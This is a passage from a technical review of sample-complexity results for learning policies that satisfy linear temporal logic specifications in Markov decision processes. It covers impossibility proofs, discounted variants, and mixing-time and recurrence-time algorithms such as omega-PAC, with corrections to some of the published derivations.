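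Suppose the formula is not a guarantee formula. Its Rabin automaton must then contain an accepting cycle, reachable from the start, from which a path leads to a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, any run that reached an accepting cycle would be certain to satisfy the formula, which would make it a guarantee formula. Going around the accepting cycle forever gives the uncommittable word, and the path to the rejecting cycle gives the detour. The same argument works for a formula that is not a safety formula, with accepting and rejecting cycles exchanged.

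In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no learning method has a PAC guarantee for the whole class of safety specifications. This theorem is weaker than the result of Yang and colleagues, who determine whether each individual LTL formula is learnable, because a single unlearnable safety specification is enough to prove it.

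The two papers also count differently. Alur and colleagues have the method return a new policy after every step, and they allow at most N of these policies, over an infinite run of learning, to be not near-optimal. Their proof makes the rare transition so improbable that it will probably not occur in the first 2N + 1 steps. Each of the 2N + 1 policies is not near-optimal in at least one of two processes, so more than N of them are not near-optimal in one of the processes. This criterion is easier to meet than one that requires the planner to announce when it has finished, so the impossibility does not come from that requirement.

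### Why a time limit makes learning possible

With a time limit, a transition too rare to show up in the data has little effect on the probability of satisfying the specification. If a run in M₁ or M₂ must reach h within 100 steps, the best policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If p is below about 0.00105, this probability is less than 0.1, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best. If p is larger, 2,186 samples are enough to choose the right action with probability at least 0.95. That many samples are therefore enough for the pair at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, whatever p is.

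The general proof uses a product model whose automaton reaches its verdict within H steps. A reward of 1 on reaching the accepting state makes the expected total reward equal to the satisfaction probability. The planner can then use any method with a PAC guarantee for rewards over a fixed horizon. Yang and colleagues use one by Dann and colleagues, which needs on the order of

(S · A · H³/ε² + S² · A · H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

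transitions, up to further logarithmic factors, where S is the number of product states and A the number of actions.

Steier gives S · A · H³/ε² runs of H steps, again up to logarithmic factors, as the current rate for finite-horizon problems, and reports that no method can improve on it in the worst case. Each run has H transitions, so this is H times the leading term above. The setting is harder, however, because the transition probabilities, which are fixed in an ordinary MDP, may change from step to step, so there are H times as many unknowns.

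In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and S grows with it. This factor arises because the analysis treats the whole product as unknown, although the planner knows the automaton. With a simulator, the planner can avoid this factor by estimating only the original MDP. By the error-propagation lemma, a policy that is optimal on the estimates loses at most 2NHα, where N is now the number of MDP states and α is the largest error in any transition probability. Setting α = ε/(2NH) in Hoeffding's inequality gives about 2N²H²/ε² samples per state and action, times a logarithmic factor. The formula then affects the number of samples only through H.

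### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing learning methods need more samples when transitions are rarer. They tested 15 methods, combining five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of these reward schemes, which gives a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and uses different discount factors in accepting and other states.

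The main test used the task F h in a process of the same kind as in the proof. The probability p took five values from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples N took 21 values from 10 to 100,000, both in geometric progression. For each of the 105 combinations, the researchers repeated the learning many times and estimated how often the resulting policy was within 0.1 of the optimum. For the method of Bozkurt and colleagues combined with Q-learning, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased, and the rise came at larger N when p was smaller. The other methods gave similar results.

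The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate as growing "exponentially" as p decreases, which is misleading if it suggests exponential growth in 1/p. Each of the five values of p is about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so a number of samples proportional to 1/p grows by a factor of about 3.2 at every step. This growth is exponential in the number of steps but only linear in 1/p. The lower bound follows this pattern, rising from about 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001 for a method that treats the two actions alike and has a 90 per cent success rate. If a method did need exponentially many samples in 1/p here, that would be a flaw in the method, since a planner that waits for an exit needs about 1/p samples.

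A second test used a grid world in which the robot has to reach a goal and avoid trapping cells. On ordinary cells, each move fails with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, leaving the robot where it is. The number of samples again depended on the transition probabilities, but this test gives little evidence about rare transitions because a move succeeds at least one time in ten. The experiments show that the tested methods slow down as the proof predicts, but only the proof shows that every method must do so.

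### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem rules out sample bounds that depend only on the formula, ε, δ and the size of the MDP. It does not rule out bounds that also depend on the transition probabilities. For example, 2,302 samples are enough to tell M₁ from M₂ with δ = 0.05 if the planner knows that p is at least 0.001. The bounds of Fu and Topcu and of Perez and colleagues are consistent with the theorem because they contain quantities that depend on the transition probabilities and grow without limit as p goes to 0.

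Knowing the support alone is not enough. It would distinguish M₁ from M₂ in the example above, but not after a small change. Suppose that in M₁ an exit by a₁ leads to h with probability 0.9 and to q otherwise, while an exit by a₂ leads to q with probability 0.9 and to h otherwise. In M₂ the two actions are swapped. Both processes now have the same support and a best achievable value of 0.9. Any policy's values in the two processes still add up to 1, so the same proof gives the same lower bound for ε below 0.4.

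Alur and colleagues summarise Fu and Topcu's result as a PAC algorithm for LTL that assumes a known support. As the example shows, that assumption alone could not give a bound that is independent of the transition probabilities. Fu and Topcu's bound also depends on a time horizon that varies with those probabilities.

The theorem also does not rule out learning in the limit. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any learning method converges with probability 1 to the best achievable value for every LTL formula. Chatterjee's continuity result implies that a simple method does. The planner explores at random with resets, so it tries every action in every reachable state infinitely often. After each step, it computes an optimal memoryless policy on the estimated product. No function of ε, δ and the size of the MDP can bound how long convergence takes.

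### Changing the specification

The user can change the specification instead of assuming more about the process. The simplest change is to add a fixed time limit, which turns G ¬fail into "no failure in the first H steps". Such formulas are long in ordinary LTL, where "working for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have designed languages in which the limit is written as a number.

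Specifications about repetition lose the most meaning when LTL is interpreted over finite runs. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, point out that G F p and F G p then both mean that p is true at the last step. A robot that should return repeatedly to its charging station would satisfy the formula by being there once, at the end.

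A less restrictive alternative is to give each run a score between 0 and 1 that depends little on the distant future. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective can be learned if its score is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every ε there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A score that is always 0 or 1 meets this condition exactly when it is finitary. If the score is also *computable*, meaning that a program can approximate it to any accuracy from a long enough part of the run, a program can find H and carry out the learning in bounded time.

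The proof replaces the score by an approximation that looks only at the first H steps and fills in the rest of the run arbitrarily. It then treats each possible history as a separate state and applies a learning method for fixed horizons. If the approximation is within ε/3 of the true score and the method finds a policy within ε/3 of the best for the approximation, the policy is within ε of the best for the true score. (The paper uses ε/2 for both errors, which is slightly too much but does not affect the theorem.)

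This construction shows only that a finite number of samples is enough. With three states, two actions and H = 230, there are about 10¹⁷⁹ histories, so Yang and colleagues drop the requirement that the number of samples be polynomial. For many scores, a small automaton can replace the full history. The continuity condition is also not necessary. A score that is 1 for every run except the one with the pattern abaabaaab…, where the blocks of a keep getting longer, is not continuous. Learning is still trivial, because a memoryless policy in a finite MDP produces that run with probability 0, which makes every memoryless policy optimal.

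Discounted LTL uses scores of this kind. In the version of Alur and colleagues, each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. If a run first reaches the goal at step n, F goal has the score λⁿ, and if it first fails at step n, G ¬fail has the score 1 − λⁿ. A run that never reaches the goal scores 0, and a run that never fails scores 1. The value of a policy is its expected score. In the exit example, the value of G ¬fail is

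(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λp),

which, like the discounted reward for working steps, has no jump at p = 0. Alur and colleagues show that a PAC learning algorithm exists for all discounted LTL formulas.

However, the discounted value is no longer a satisfaction probability. With λ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the exit example has a value of about 0.91, although the system is certain to fail eventually. A system that fails at the first step with probability 0.09 and otherwise works forever has about the same value. In ordinary LTL, the satisfaction probabilities are 0 and 0.91, so a user who cares whether the system ever fails could not use the discounted value to distinguish the two cases.

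Combining operators can change the meaning further. "Always p, and eventually not p" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, a conjunction takes the lower of its two scores, so a run that keeps p true for k steps and then makes it false scores the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, a policy that makes p false after 69 steps scores almost 0.5. If a formula uses different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory, and Alur and colleagues describe computing one as an open problem even for a known MDP. If all the factors are equal, finite memory is enough and an optimal policy is computable.

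*Geometric LTL*, by Littman and colleagues, gives each operator a random deadline, which keeps the score a probability. The operator expires with a fixed probability θ at every step, so G ¬fail means that no failure occurs before the deadline. Yang and colleagues prove that this logic is PAC-learnable too. The horizon in their proof extends until all deadlines in a formula fall on the same step, which makes it long. With θ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it is about 230 steps for one operator and about 23,000 for two.

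Weaker discounting stays closer to ordinary LTL but needs more samples. For a single F or G, the horizon is the smallest H with λᴴ ≤ ε. At ε = 0.1, H is 230 steps for λ = 0.99 and about 23,000 for λ = 0.9999. If the number of runs grows as H³, a hundredfold longer horizon requires a million times as many runs.

In the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the policy with the highest discounted reward is also optimal for the original LTL formula if the discount factors are close enough to 1. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, so a planner that does not know these probabilities cannot choose factors that are guaranteed to be close enough.

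Even with suitable factors, a policy that is nearly optimal for the discounted objective can be the worst possible one for the original. In the two-action exit example, action a is always safe and action b fails with probability p. A policy that chooses a for 1,000 steps and b from then on fails with probability 1, but with λ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, its discounted value for G ¬fail is within a millionth of the optimum. Alur and colleagues prove a more general result about translations to discounted reward that simulate each step of the new process with at most one step of the original. No such translation can ensure, in every MDP, that a policy close enough to the optimum for the reward is also near-optimal for a safety specification.

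## Sample bounds that assume a mixing time

Adding a time limit to a specification makes it learnable but changes its meaning. Fu and Topcu keep the original specification and assume instead that the planner is given a number T such that, when an optimal policy reaches an accepting end component, it nearly always does so within T steps. The planner can then learn as though T were a time limit, and the number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

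### The mixing time

For a policy and a product state v, let U_t(v) be the probability of reaching an accepting end component from v within t steps, and let U(v) be the probability of ever reaching one. The policy's *mixing time* for a tolerance ε is the smallest t such that

U(v) − U_t(v) ≤ ε for every product state v.

T is the mixing time of an optimal policy, or any number above it.

In the process M₁ from the impossibility proof, the best policy reaches the goal within t steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. For ε = 0.1, its mixing time T is 2,302 steps if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. So T grows as 1/p, like the lower bound on the number of samples.

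The idea of assuming a mixing time comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which studies long-run average reward. In one example, a process earns nothing in its first state and moves, with probability Δ per step, to a high-reward state that it never leaves. Even the best policy takes about 1/Δ steps to approach its long-run average, so no learner can be expected to do so much sooner. Kearns and Singh therefore compare the learner only with policies that mix within T steps.

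T can be very large even if no transition is rare. Suppose a robot has to climb 20 rungs, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and a failure sends the robot back to the ground. It needs about 2.1 million attempts on average to reach the top, and each extra rung doubles that number. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) point out that T can be exponential in the size of the MDP, so a bound that is polynomial in T need not be polynomial in the size of the MDP.

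### Learning with an optimistic sink

The algorithm adapts *R-max*, a method for average reward by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002). It divides the states of the MDP into known and unknown, and all states start as unknown. A state becomes *known* once the planner has tried every action there often enough to estimate each transition probability to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states.

The planner builds a product model from the known states only. It redirects every transition into an unknown state to a single extra state, the *sink*, which the run never leaves and counts as accepting. Then it computes the policy with the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component or the sink within T steps. It follows this policy and records the transitions until another state becomes known, then rebuilds the model.

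The sink counts as accepting, so the model treats every unknown state as certain success. The policy therefore heads for unknown states unless it can do as well by staying in known ones. With this optimistic sink, the planner computes only one policy, whereas Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm computed separate policies for exploring and exploiting and chose between them.

The *explore-or-exploit lemma* shows why this works. Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities of the known states exactly. Then, for any α between 0 and 1, its current policy either achieves a T-step value within α of the best possible in the true process or has probability at least α of visiting an unknown state within T steps.

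The model never underestimates a policy's true probability of success within T steps, because it gives the correct probability to runs that stay among known states and counts every run that enters an unknown state as a success. The current policy's value in the model is also at least the best true T-step value. If the current policy's true value is more than α below the best, the model overestimates it by more than α. Only runs that enter an unknown state and then fail to reach the target in time can cause that overestimate, so their probability is more than α.

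The lemma limits how long exploration can last. If each of A actions in each of N states needs n samples, there are NAn useful samples to collect. A T-step phase in which the policy is not near-optimal yields at least one of them with probability α or more, so on average there are at most NAn/α such phases.

The algorithm stops when every state is known. A near-optimal policy may never visit some states, so Fu and Topcu add random restarts. If the run has entered an accepting end component of the estimated model, or a state that the current action seems never to leave, the planner restarts it from a random state with a probability that the user sets. As Ashok and colleagues note, the method therefore needs to start runs in states other than the initial one, which run access does not allow. A run caught in a loop of two rejecting states meets neither restart condition. Restarting after every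 T steps would fix this.

### The 3ε theorem

Once all states are known, the planner computes the best T-step policy on the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's T-step value is within 3ε of the best achievable true value from every product state. One ε comes from the mixing time, because an optimal policy loses at most ε if it has only T steps. The other 2ε comes from the error-propagation lemma, which bounds the loss from planning on the estimates over T steps. For a total error of 0.01, a user therefore sets ε = 0.0033. More steps can only increase the probability of reaching an accepting end component, so the same bound holds for the policy's satisfaction probability without a time limit.

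The best T-step policy may depend on how many steps are left. In the task with a safe and a risky procedure, for example, the risky one is better only when there is time for a single attempt. Kearns and Singh therefore describe a T-step policy as a sequence of T decision rules. Fu and Topcu return a single rule that depends only on the product state, which leaves a gap in their proof. Letting the policy also count steps removes the gap.

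The same argument gives a certified lower bound on the returned policy's true satisfaction probability, namely the policy's nominal T-step value minus ε. This bound holds for any T that the planner used, even one below the mixing time, as long as the estimated support is correct and the estimates are accurate enough for that T.

### How the formula affects the number of samples

For a given T, the number of samples does not depend on the size of the automaton, because N in the error-propagation lemma is the number of MDP states. When an MDP state becomes known, it becomes known for every automaton state, so the planner recomputes its policy at most N times, whatever the formula. Only the computing time grows with the automaton, because each recomputation runs on the whole product.

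A longer formula can still require many more samples because it can lengthen T. For example, suppose a two-state MDP models a fair coin, and the specification is that 20 heads in a row eventually appear. This is like the ladder problem, except that the automaton now counts the rungs. The automaton needs only about 20 states, but T is about 6 million steps for ε = 0.05. Requiring one more head adds one automaton state and doubles T.

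### Two experiments

Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on their eight-state MDP with the specification to visit q₃ infinitely often. They set δ = 0.05 and used T = 15 as an estimated upper bound on the mixing time in all three runs. In the table, ε is the total error allowed, of which the algorithm used a third.

| ε | Steps until all states were known | Policy obtained | Largest loss in any state |
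|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55,321 | Suboptimal action in q₀ | 0.00445 |
| 0.02 | 136,403 | Optimal | 0 |
| 0.01 | 274,968 | Optimal | 0 |

In the first run, the policy satisfied the specification from the initial state q₀ with probability 0.22 instead of 0.22445. In the third run, the planner had the optimal policy after 204,468 steps but needed another 70,500 to meet its stopping criterion.

The second experiment used a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. A move reached the intended cell with probability 0.9 to 0.95 on pavement, 0.85 to 0.9 on grass, 0.8 to 0.85 on gravel, and 0.75 to 0.8 on sand. Otherwise the robot landed in a cell next to the intended one. It had to visit three regions in order, repeatedly, and avoid unsafe cells. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and T = 50, all states were known after 155,089 steps, and the resulting policy was optimal. The computation took 1,593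 seconds, most of it spent searching the product for end components. The policy changed only four times, once for each type of terrain, which suggests that cells with the same terrain shared their estimates.

### When a transition counts as known

These step counts are surprisingly low for the accuracy that the proof requires. The explanation seems to lie in the rule for calling a transition known. In the preprint of their paper, Fu and Topcu call a transition known when

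Var · k ≤ ε/(NT).

Here Var = p̂(1 − p̂)/(n + 1) is the estimated variance of the observed frequency p̂ after n samples, and k is the critical value of the normal distribution, 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The error-propagation lemma requires the error to be at most ε/(NT), and the usual 95 per cent limit on the error is k√Var, where √Var is the standard deviation. The printed rule uses Var instead of √Var. For small errors, Var is far smaller than √Var, so the rule is satisfied much too early.

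The paper does not make this comparison, but its own settings show how large the difference is. With ε = 0.0033, N = 8 and T = 15, the permitted error is about 0.000028. For a transition with probability 0.5, the two versions of the rule require very different numbers of samples per state-action pair:

| Quantity in the rule | Samples per pair |
|---|---|
| Variance, as printed | about 17,600 |
| Standard deviation | about 1.2 billion |

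After 17,600 samples, the 95 per cent limit on the error is still 0.0074. Multiplying this limit by NT gives a bound of 0.89 on the error in the T-step value of a single policy. The bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy is twice that, which is more than 1 and therefore rules out no possible loss.

The printed rule can also lead to a wrong choice far more often than δ allows. Consider a planner that chooses once between two actions, one leading to the goal with probability 0.52 and the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise leading to a trap. To keep the total error within 0.01, the planner has to choose the better action. With N = 3, T = 1 and δ = 0.05, the printed rule is satisfied after about 440 samples of each action, but the worse action then looks better about 27 per cent of the time. With the standard deviation, the rule requires about 780,000 samples of each action,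 and the chance of a wrong choice is negligible.

The reported step counts suggest that the experiments used the variance. Under the printed rule, the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε, while a rule based on the standard deviation would make it proportional to 1/ε². Going from ε = 0.02 to 0.01 multiplied the number of steps by 2.02, and going from 0.05 to 0.02 multiplied it by 2.47, whereas 1/ε² scaling would have given factors of 4 and 6.25. The totals also about match the printed rule, since each run took between 15.4 and 15.7 times the number of steps the rule requires for one pair, and the process has at most 16 pairs. With the standard deviation, the longest run would have provided less than a thousandth of the samples needed for a single pair with transition probabilities near 0.5.

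The gridworld result also fits the printed rule if cells of the same terrain share estimates and N is three, the number of cells a move can lead to. The rule then requires between 150,000 and 200,000 samples in total, depending on where the true probabilities lie in their ranges. With N = 100, it would require roughly half a million samples for a single action on sand.

Earlier analyses required many more samples. Kearns and Singh needed a number proportional to (NT/ε)⁴, because their version of the error-propagation lemma required estimates accurate to the order of (ε/(NT))². Brafman and Tennenholtz relaxed the required accuracy to the order of ε/(NT), and a simple tail bound then gave them (NT/ε)³. Hoeffding's inequality would give (NT/ε)² up to logarithmic factors, while the printed rule gives only NT/ε.

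The theorem still holds after the correction, because (NT/ε)² is still polynomial. The confidence level also needs adjusting, since k = 1.96 covers a single transition and the theorem requires all estimates to be accurate at once. For 8 states, 2 actions and 8 possible successors, a union bound raises k to about 3.55, which roughly triples the number of samples.

Fu and Topcu attribute the small errors in their experiments to the looseness of the error-propagation lemma. The lemma is loose, but the estimates in these runs probably never reached the accuracy it assumes, so the experiments do not test the guarantee. They do show that the algorithm can find good policies in two small models with relatively few samples.

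### If the planner does not know T

The user has to supply T, which according to Ashok and colleagues is at least as hard to compute as the satisfaction probability. Overestimating T only increases the number of samples required, by a factor of 100 per pair if the value is ten times too large. Underestimating T can produce a policy that is far from optimal. In M₁ with p = 0.001, even the best policy reaches the goal within 15 steps with probability 0.015. At T = 15, a policy that always takes the wrong action is therefore within 0.015 of the best, but without a time limit it fails with probability 1 while the best policy succeeds with probability 1. The certified lower bound remains valid but is close to 0.

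Fu and Topcu reply that the planner can start with T = 1 and raise it by 1 each time, and they refer to the earlier work on average reward for details. They say that an implementation that doesn't need T as an input is in progress. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's version, the learner runs the algorithm for as many steps as T = 1 requires, then for as many as T = 2 requires, and so on. Once T passes the true mixing time, every later phase is near-optimal. The losses from the early phases then shrink as a share of the total, so the average reward approaches the optimum.

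Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that this procedure has no final halting time. That matters little for a learner that keeps operating and whose performance is averaged over its lifetime. But a planner that must return a policy for a temporal specification needs a stopping rule, and later performance cannot make up for a permanent failure during a run. Raising T eventually produces near-optimal policies, but without a proof that any particular one is near-optimal.

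The planner also cannot just wait until the value stops changing. In M₁ with p = 0.001, each increase of T by 1 raises the best T-step value by at most 0.001, so the value seems to have settled long before T reaches the mixing time. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a learner in an MDP will probably recognise at some point that its model is accurate enough, for instance when every state is known. But the definition of "known" depends on T, so when every state is known, this shows only that the model is accurate enough for the current guess of T.

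### If the planner does not know the support

The algorithm does not take the support as input. Fu and Topcu argue that the planner must have identified it once all states are known. However, their error-propagation lemma assumes that the estimated and true models have the same support. Accurate estimates do not guarantee this, because an estimate of 0 is within ε/(NT) of any positive probability smaller than ε/(NT). Perez and colleagues accordingly describe the method as requiring knowledge of the graph.

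The two-action exit example shows that the mixing time cannot replace this knowledge. Action a always keeps the system working, so the working state is already in an accepting end component. An optimal policy does not need to reach one, so its mixing time is 0 and T = 1 is a valid input, however small the exit probability p of action b is.

Suppose the planner applies the corrected rule with a total error of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible standard deviation. With N = 2 and T = 1, it tries b about 346,000 times. If p is one in a million, the probability that none of these trials produces an exit is 0.71. Both actions then appear perfectly safe, and a planner that breaks ties at random chooses b half the time. It therefore returns a policy with a satisfaction probability of 0 in about 35 per cent of cases, seven times the permitted rate.

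The problem is worse with the estimated variance. If b has not yet led to an exit, p̂ is 0 for the exit and 1 for staying, so the formula gives a variance of 0 for both. Taken literally, the rule is satisfied after the first trial. Fu and Topcu state the normal approximation behind the formula only for large counts. Their random restarts keep the run from spending all its time in such a state, but they do not establish that the state has no exit.

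A planner given the support would choose a immediately, because only b can lead to failure. But the support alone is not always enough, as the version of M₁ and M₂ with identical supports showed, so the guarantee needs both the support and T. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) first learn the support as a separate problem. This step requires a known minimum transition probability. Perez and colleagues instead replace the mixing time with a recurrence time, which does grow as p becomes smaller in the exit example.

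## Sample bounds that assume a recurrence time

Fu and Topcu's mixing time depends only on an optimal policy, so it can be 0 even when another action is unsafe. Perez and colleagues replace it with a quantity that covers every memoryless policy. With this quantity, their learning algorithm doesn't need to know the support of the transition probabilities or restart from arbitrary states.

### Two rounds of a recurrent set

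Under a memoryless policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain. A run of a finite chain eventually enters a *recurrent set*, where it stays and visits every state infinitely often. In the product model, the recurrent set determines whether the run satisfies the specification.

The *ε-recurrence time* of a chain is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps from the initial state visits every state of some recurrent set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest recurrence time of any deterministic memoryless policy.

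In the two-action exit example, a policy that always chooses the unsafe action b ends up in the failure state, which is a recurrent set on its own. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the run fails within 2,995 steps with probability 0.95, and it visits the failure state a second time one step later. T is therefore 2,996 and grows in proportion to 1/p.

The second visit matters because we need to learn from a finite run which states the process can return to. The transitions in the run form a directed graph, with an arrow for each transition. If the run visits all states of a recurrent set and then visits all of them again, the graph contains a path from every state of the set to every other. We can then identify the set from the graph, as we could from an infinite run.

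However, a run can visit each state twice without completing two full rounds. For example, suppose a process stays in state x with probability 0.96 and otherwise moves to y, then stays in y with probability 1 − q and otherwise moves back to x. The specification F G y requires the run to eventually stay in y forever. For any positive q, the process keeps returning to x, so the satisfaction probability is 0. But the run x, x, y, y visits both states twice without showing a return to x. With ε = 0.05, the recurrence time T as defined is about 115 steps for every very small q. A planner that has not yet observed a return would compute a satisfaction probability of 1, and this T would not make it sample long enough to observe one.

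The proof by Perez and colleagues assumes that the arrows connect the whole set, so it needs two full rounds. If the definition requires two rounds, T grows as 1/q in this example and the proof is valid. The results below use this stronger definition.

### A certificate from finite runs

For a fixed memoryless policy, T is enough to obtain a certificate directly from runs. Earlier, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify G ¬fail because no finite run counted as a success. Perez and colleagues sketch a way around this. The planner samples C runs of T steps, reads off the recurrent set of each, and calculates the fraction of runs whose set is accepting. At most a share ε of runs are unfinished on average, and Hoeffding's inequality adds another ε for sampling error. The fraction is therefore within 2ε of the true satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

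C ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 738 runs regardless of the MDP's size, and the observed fraction minus 0.1 is a certified lower bound. Checking the unsafe policy in the exit example at p = 0.001 takes about 2.2 million steps.

### The ω-PAC algorithm

Finding a good policy is harder, because there are too many policies to check one by one. The gridworld discussed below has only 12 states and 4 actions, but about 17 million memoryless policies. Instead of checking each policy, Perez and colleagues' algorithm, *ω-PAC*, learns a model. Like Fu and Topcu's algorithm, it builds on R-max.

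Here single state-action pairs, rather than whole states, become known, each after k visits, and every unknown pair leads to the optimistic sink. The planner repeats three steps:

1. Compute a memoryless policy that is optimal in the model, with no time limit.
2. Follow it for T steps from the initial state of the real process.
3. Update the counts and the model.

It stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs, and returns that policy.

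In the exit example, both actions start out unknown, and the planner assumes that each has a satisfaction probability of 1. If it chooses the safe action a first, it samples a k times, finds no exit and may stop without trying b. If it chooses b first, it eventually records exits, computes a satisfaction probability of 0 for b and switches to a. Each exit leaves the system in the failure state for the rest of that run, but the next run starts in the working state again.

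The algorithm always starts from the initial state, so it needs only run access. Its guarantee applies only to that state, whereas Fu and Topcu's covers every product state. The planner computes policies without a time limit, which avoids the gap in Fu and Topcu's proof.

### The 3ε and 6ε bounds

The proof first compares the true chain of a single memoryless policy with an estimated chain. Let N be the number of product states. If every estimated transition probability is within ε/(NT) of the true one, then by the error-propagation lemma, the probability of any event decided within T steps differs by at most ε between the two chains. This includes events that depend on how often the run has visited each state, because the visit counts update deterministically and add no branches.

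In the true chain, a run completes two rounds of a recurrent set within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. In the estimated chain, a run completes two rounds of one of these sets with probability at least 1 − 2ε. Any such set is also recurrent in the estimated chain. Its states are connected because a run can complete two rounds of them, and no estimated transition leaves the set because the planner observes only transitions that exist in the true chain.

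The probability of completing two rounds of an accepting set differs by at most ε between the two chains. Unfinished runs in the estimated chain can add at most another 2ε, so the satisfaction probabilities differ by at most 3ε.

The planner may thus overestimate its chosen policy by up to 3ε and underestimate the best one by up to 3ε, so the returned policy is 6ε-optimal. This bound holds even when some pairs are unknown, because the returned policy cannot reach them, and counting them as successes in the model cannot lower the estimate for policies that can.

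Applying the argument to rejecting sets too improves these constants. If the true satisfaction probability is v, the true chain completes two rounds of an accepting set in time with probability at least v − ε, so the estimated chain does so with probability at least v − 2ε. The same reasoning for rejecting sets shows that the estimated satisfaction probability is at most v + 2ε. The error per policy is therefore at most 2ε, and the returned policy is 4ε-optimal.

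The proof allows the estimated model to lack some true transitions, so the planner does not need to know the support. A missing transition can have a probability of at most ε/(NT), so a run of T steps will rarely use one. In the exit example, the permitted error is about p/120, so an estimate of 0 for the exit probability is not accurate enough. T therefore contains information about p that the mixing time does not.

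### How many visits make a pair known

To reach this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ, Perez and colleagues set

k = (N²T² / (2ε²)) · ln(2NA/δ),

where A is the number of actions. For the exit example with p = 0.001 and ε = δ = 0.05, k is about 36 billion. A planner that only wanted to see one exit with 95 per cent confidence would need 2,995 trials of b. The difference grows as p shrinks, because k is proportional to T², and hence to 1/p², while the number of trials needed to see an exit is proportional to 1/p.

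The derivation of k contains a small error. The lemma is supposed to cover all successors of a state at once, but its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to only a single fixed successor. A union bound over N successors changes the logarithm to ln(2N²A/δ), which adds ln N. In the gridworld, this raises k from 71 million to 97 million. The theorem remains true with the larger k, and the number of samples is still polynomial.

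Another repair actually lowers k. The error-propagation argument does not need every single transition to be accurate to within ε/(NT). It is enough that the estimated probability of every *set* of successors is within ε/T of the true one. There are 2ᴺ such sets, and a union bound over them gives

k = (T² / (2ε²)) · (N ln 2 + ln(NA/δ)).

This grows as N rather than N², apart from logarithms. For the gridworld it is about 1.05 million.

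The automaton affects k because N is the number of product states. The planner keeps separate counts for the same physical transition at different stages of the specification. Pooling these counts would be valid because the MDP's transition probabilities do not depend on the automaton, and it would bring the algorithm closer to Fu and Topcu's approach.

### Steps spent with a poor policy

A second theorem limits how long the planner can follow a bad policy while it learns. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the current policy is more than 9ε below the best for at most

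T · max( kNA/ε, (kNA + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) )

steps, rounded up to whole runs.

This bound follows from a version of the explore-or-exploit lemma. If the current policy is more than 9ε below the best, estimation errors account for at most 6ε of the loss, and visits to unknown pairs after the first T steps account for at most another ε. The remaining loss, which is more than 2ε, must come from visits to unknown pairs within the first T steps. Each run of T steps therefore visits an unknown pair with probability above 2ε, and the planner can make at most kNA such visits.

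The bound grows as N³AT³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of 1/ε comes from a loose choice in the last step. If each run visits an unknown pair with probability at least ε, then 2kNA/ε runs are enough for Hoeffding's inequality to give the same confidence, so the bound grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴.

The factor T³ is more costly. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, note that Perez and colleagues give no lower bound to show whether it is necessary. They study specifications of visiting a set of states infinitely often, and assume a simulator. Their method needs about

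1/r + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the average time that any deterministic memoryless policy takes to enter a recurrent set, and r is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities inside end components. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

In the exit example at p = 0.001, B is 1,000 and no transition inside an end component is rare. For a policy within 0.3 of the best, Wagner and colleagues' formula gives about 11,000 samples before constants and logarithms, compared with 36 billion for ω-PAC. The gap arises mainly because ω-PAC uses much more accurate estimates than the problem requires. The simulator matters less, because the planner can try b from the initial state anyway.

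Because of the term 1/r, a planner needs to know more than how soon runs settle. Wagner and colleagues construct a process in which every policy enters a recurrent set within two steps, but a single rare transition determines whether the run can keep returning to the target. Requiring two full rounds makes T large in such a process, so T alone covers both B and 1/r.

### The gridworld and the chain

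Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small gridworld with a trap, where the robot has to visit two cells repeatedly. The robot has four diagonal actions. North-east, for example, moves it north or east, with probability 0.4 each, and otherwise leaves it in place. The product has N = 12 states and, for ε = 1/20, a recurrence time of T = 19. The test uses δ = 1/10.

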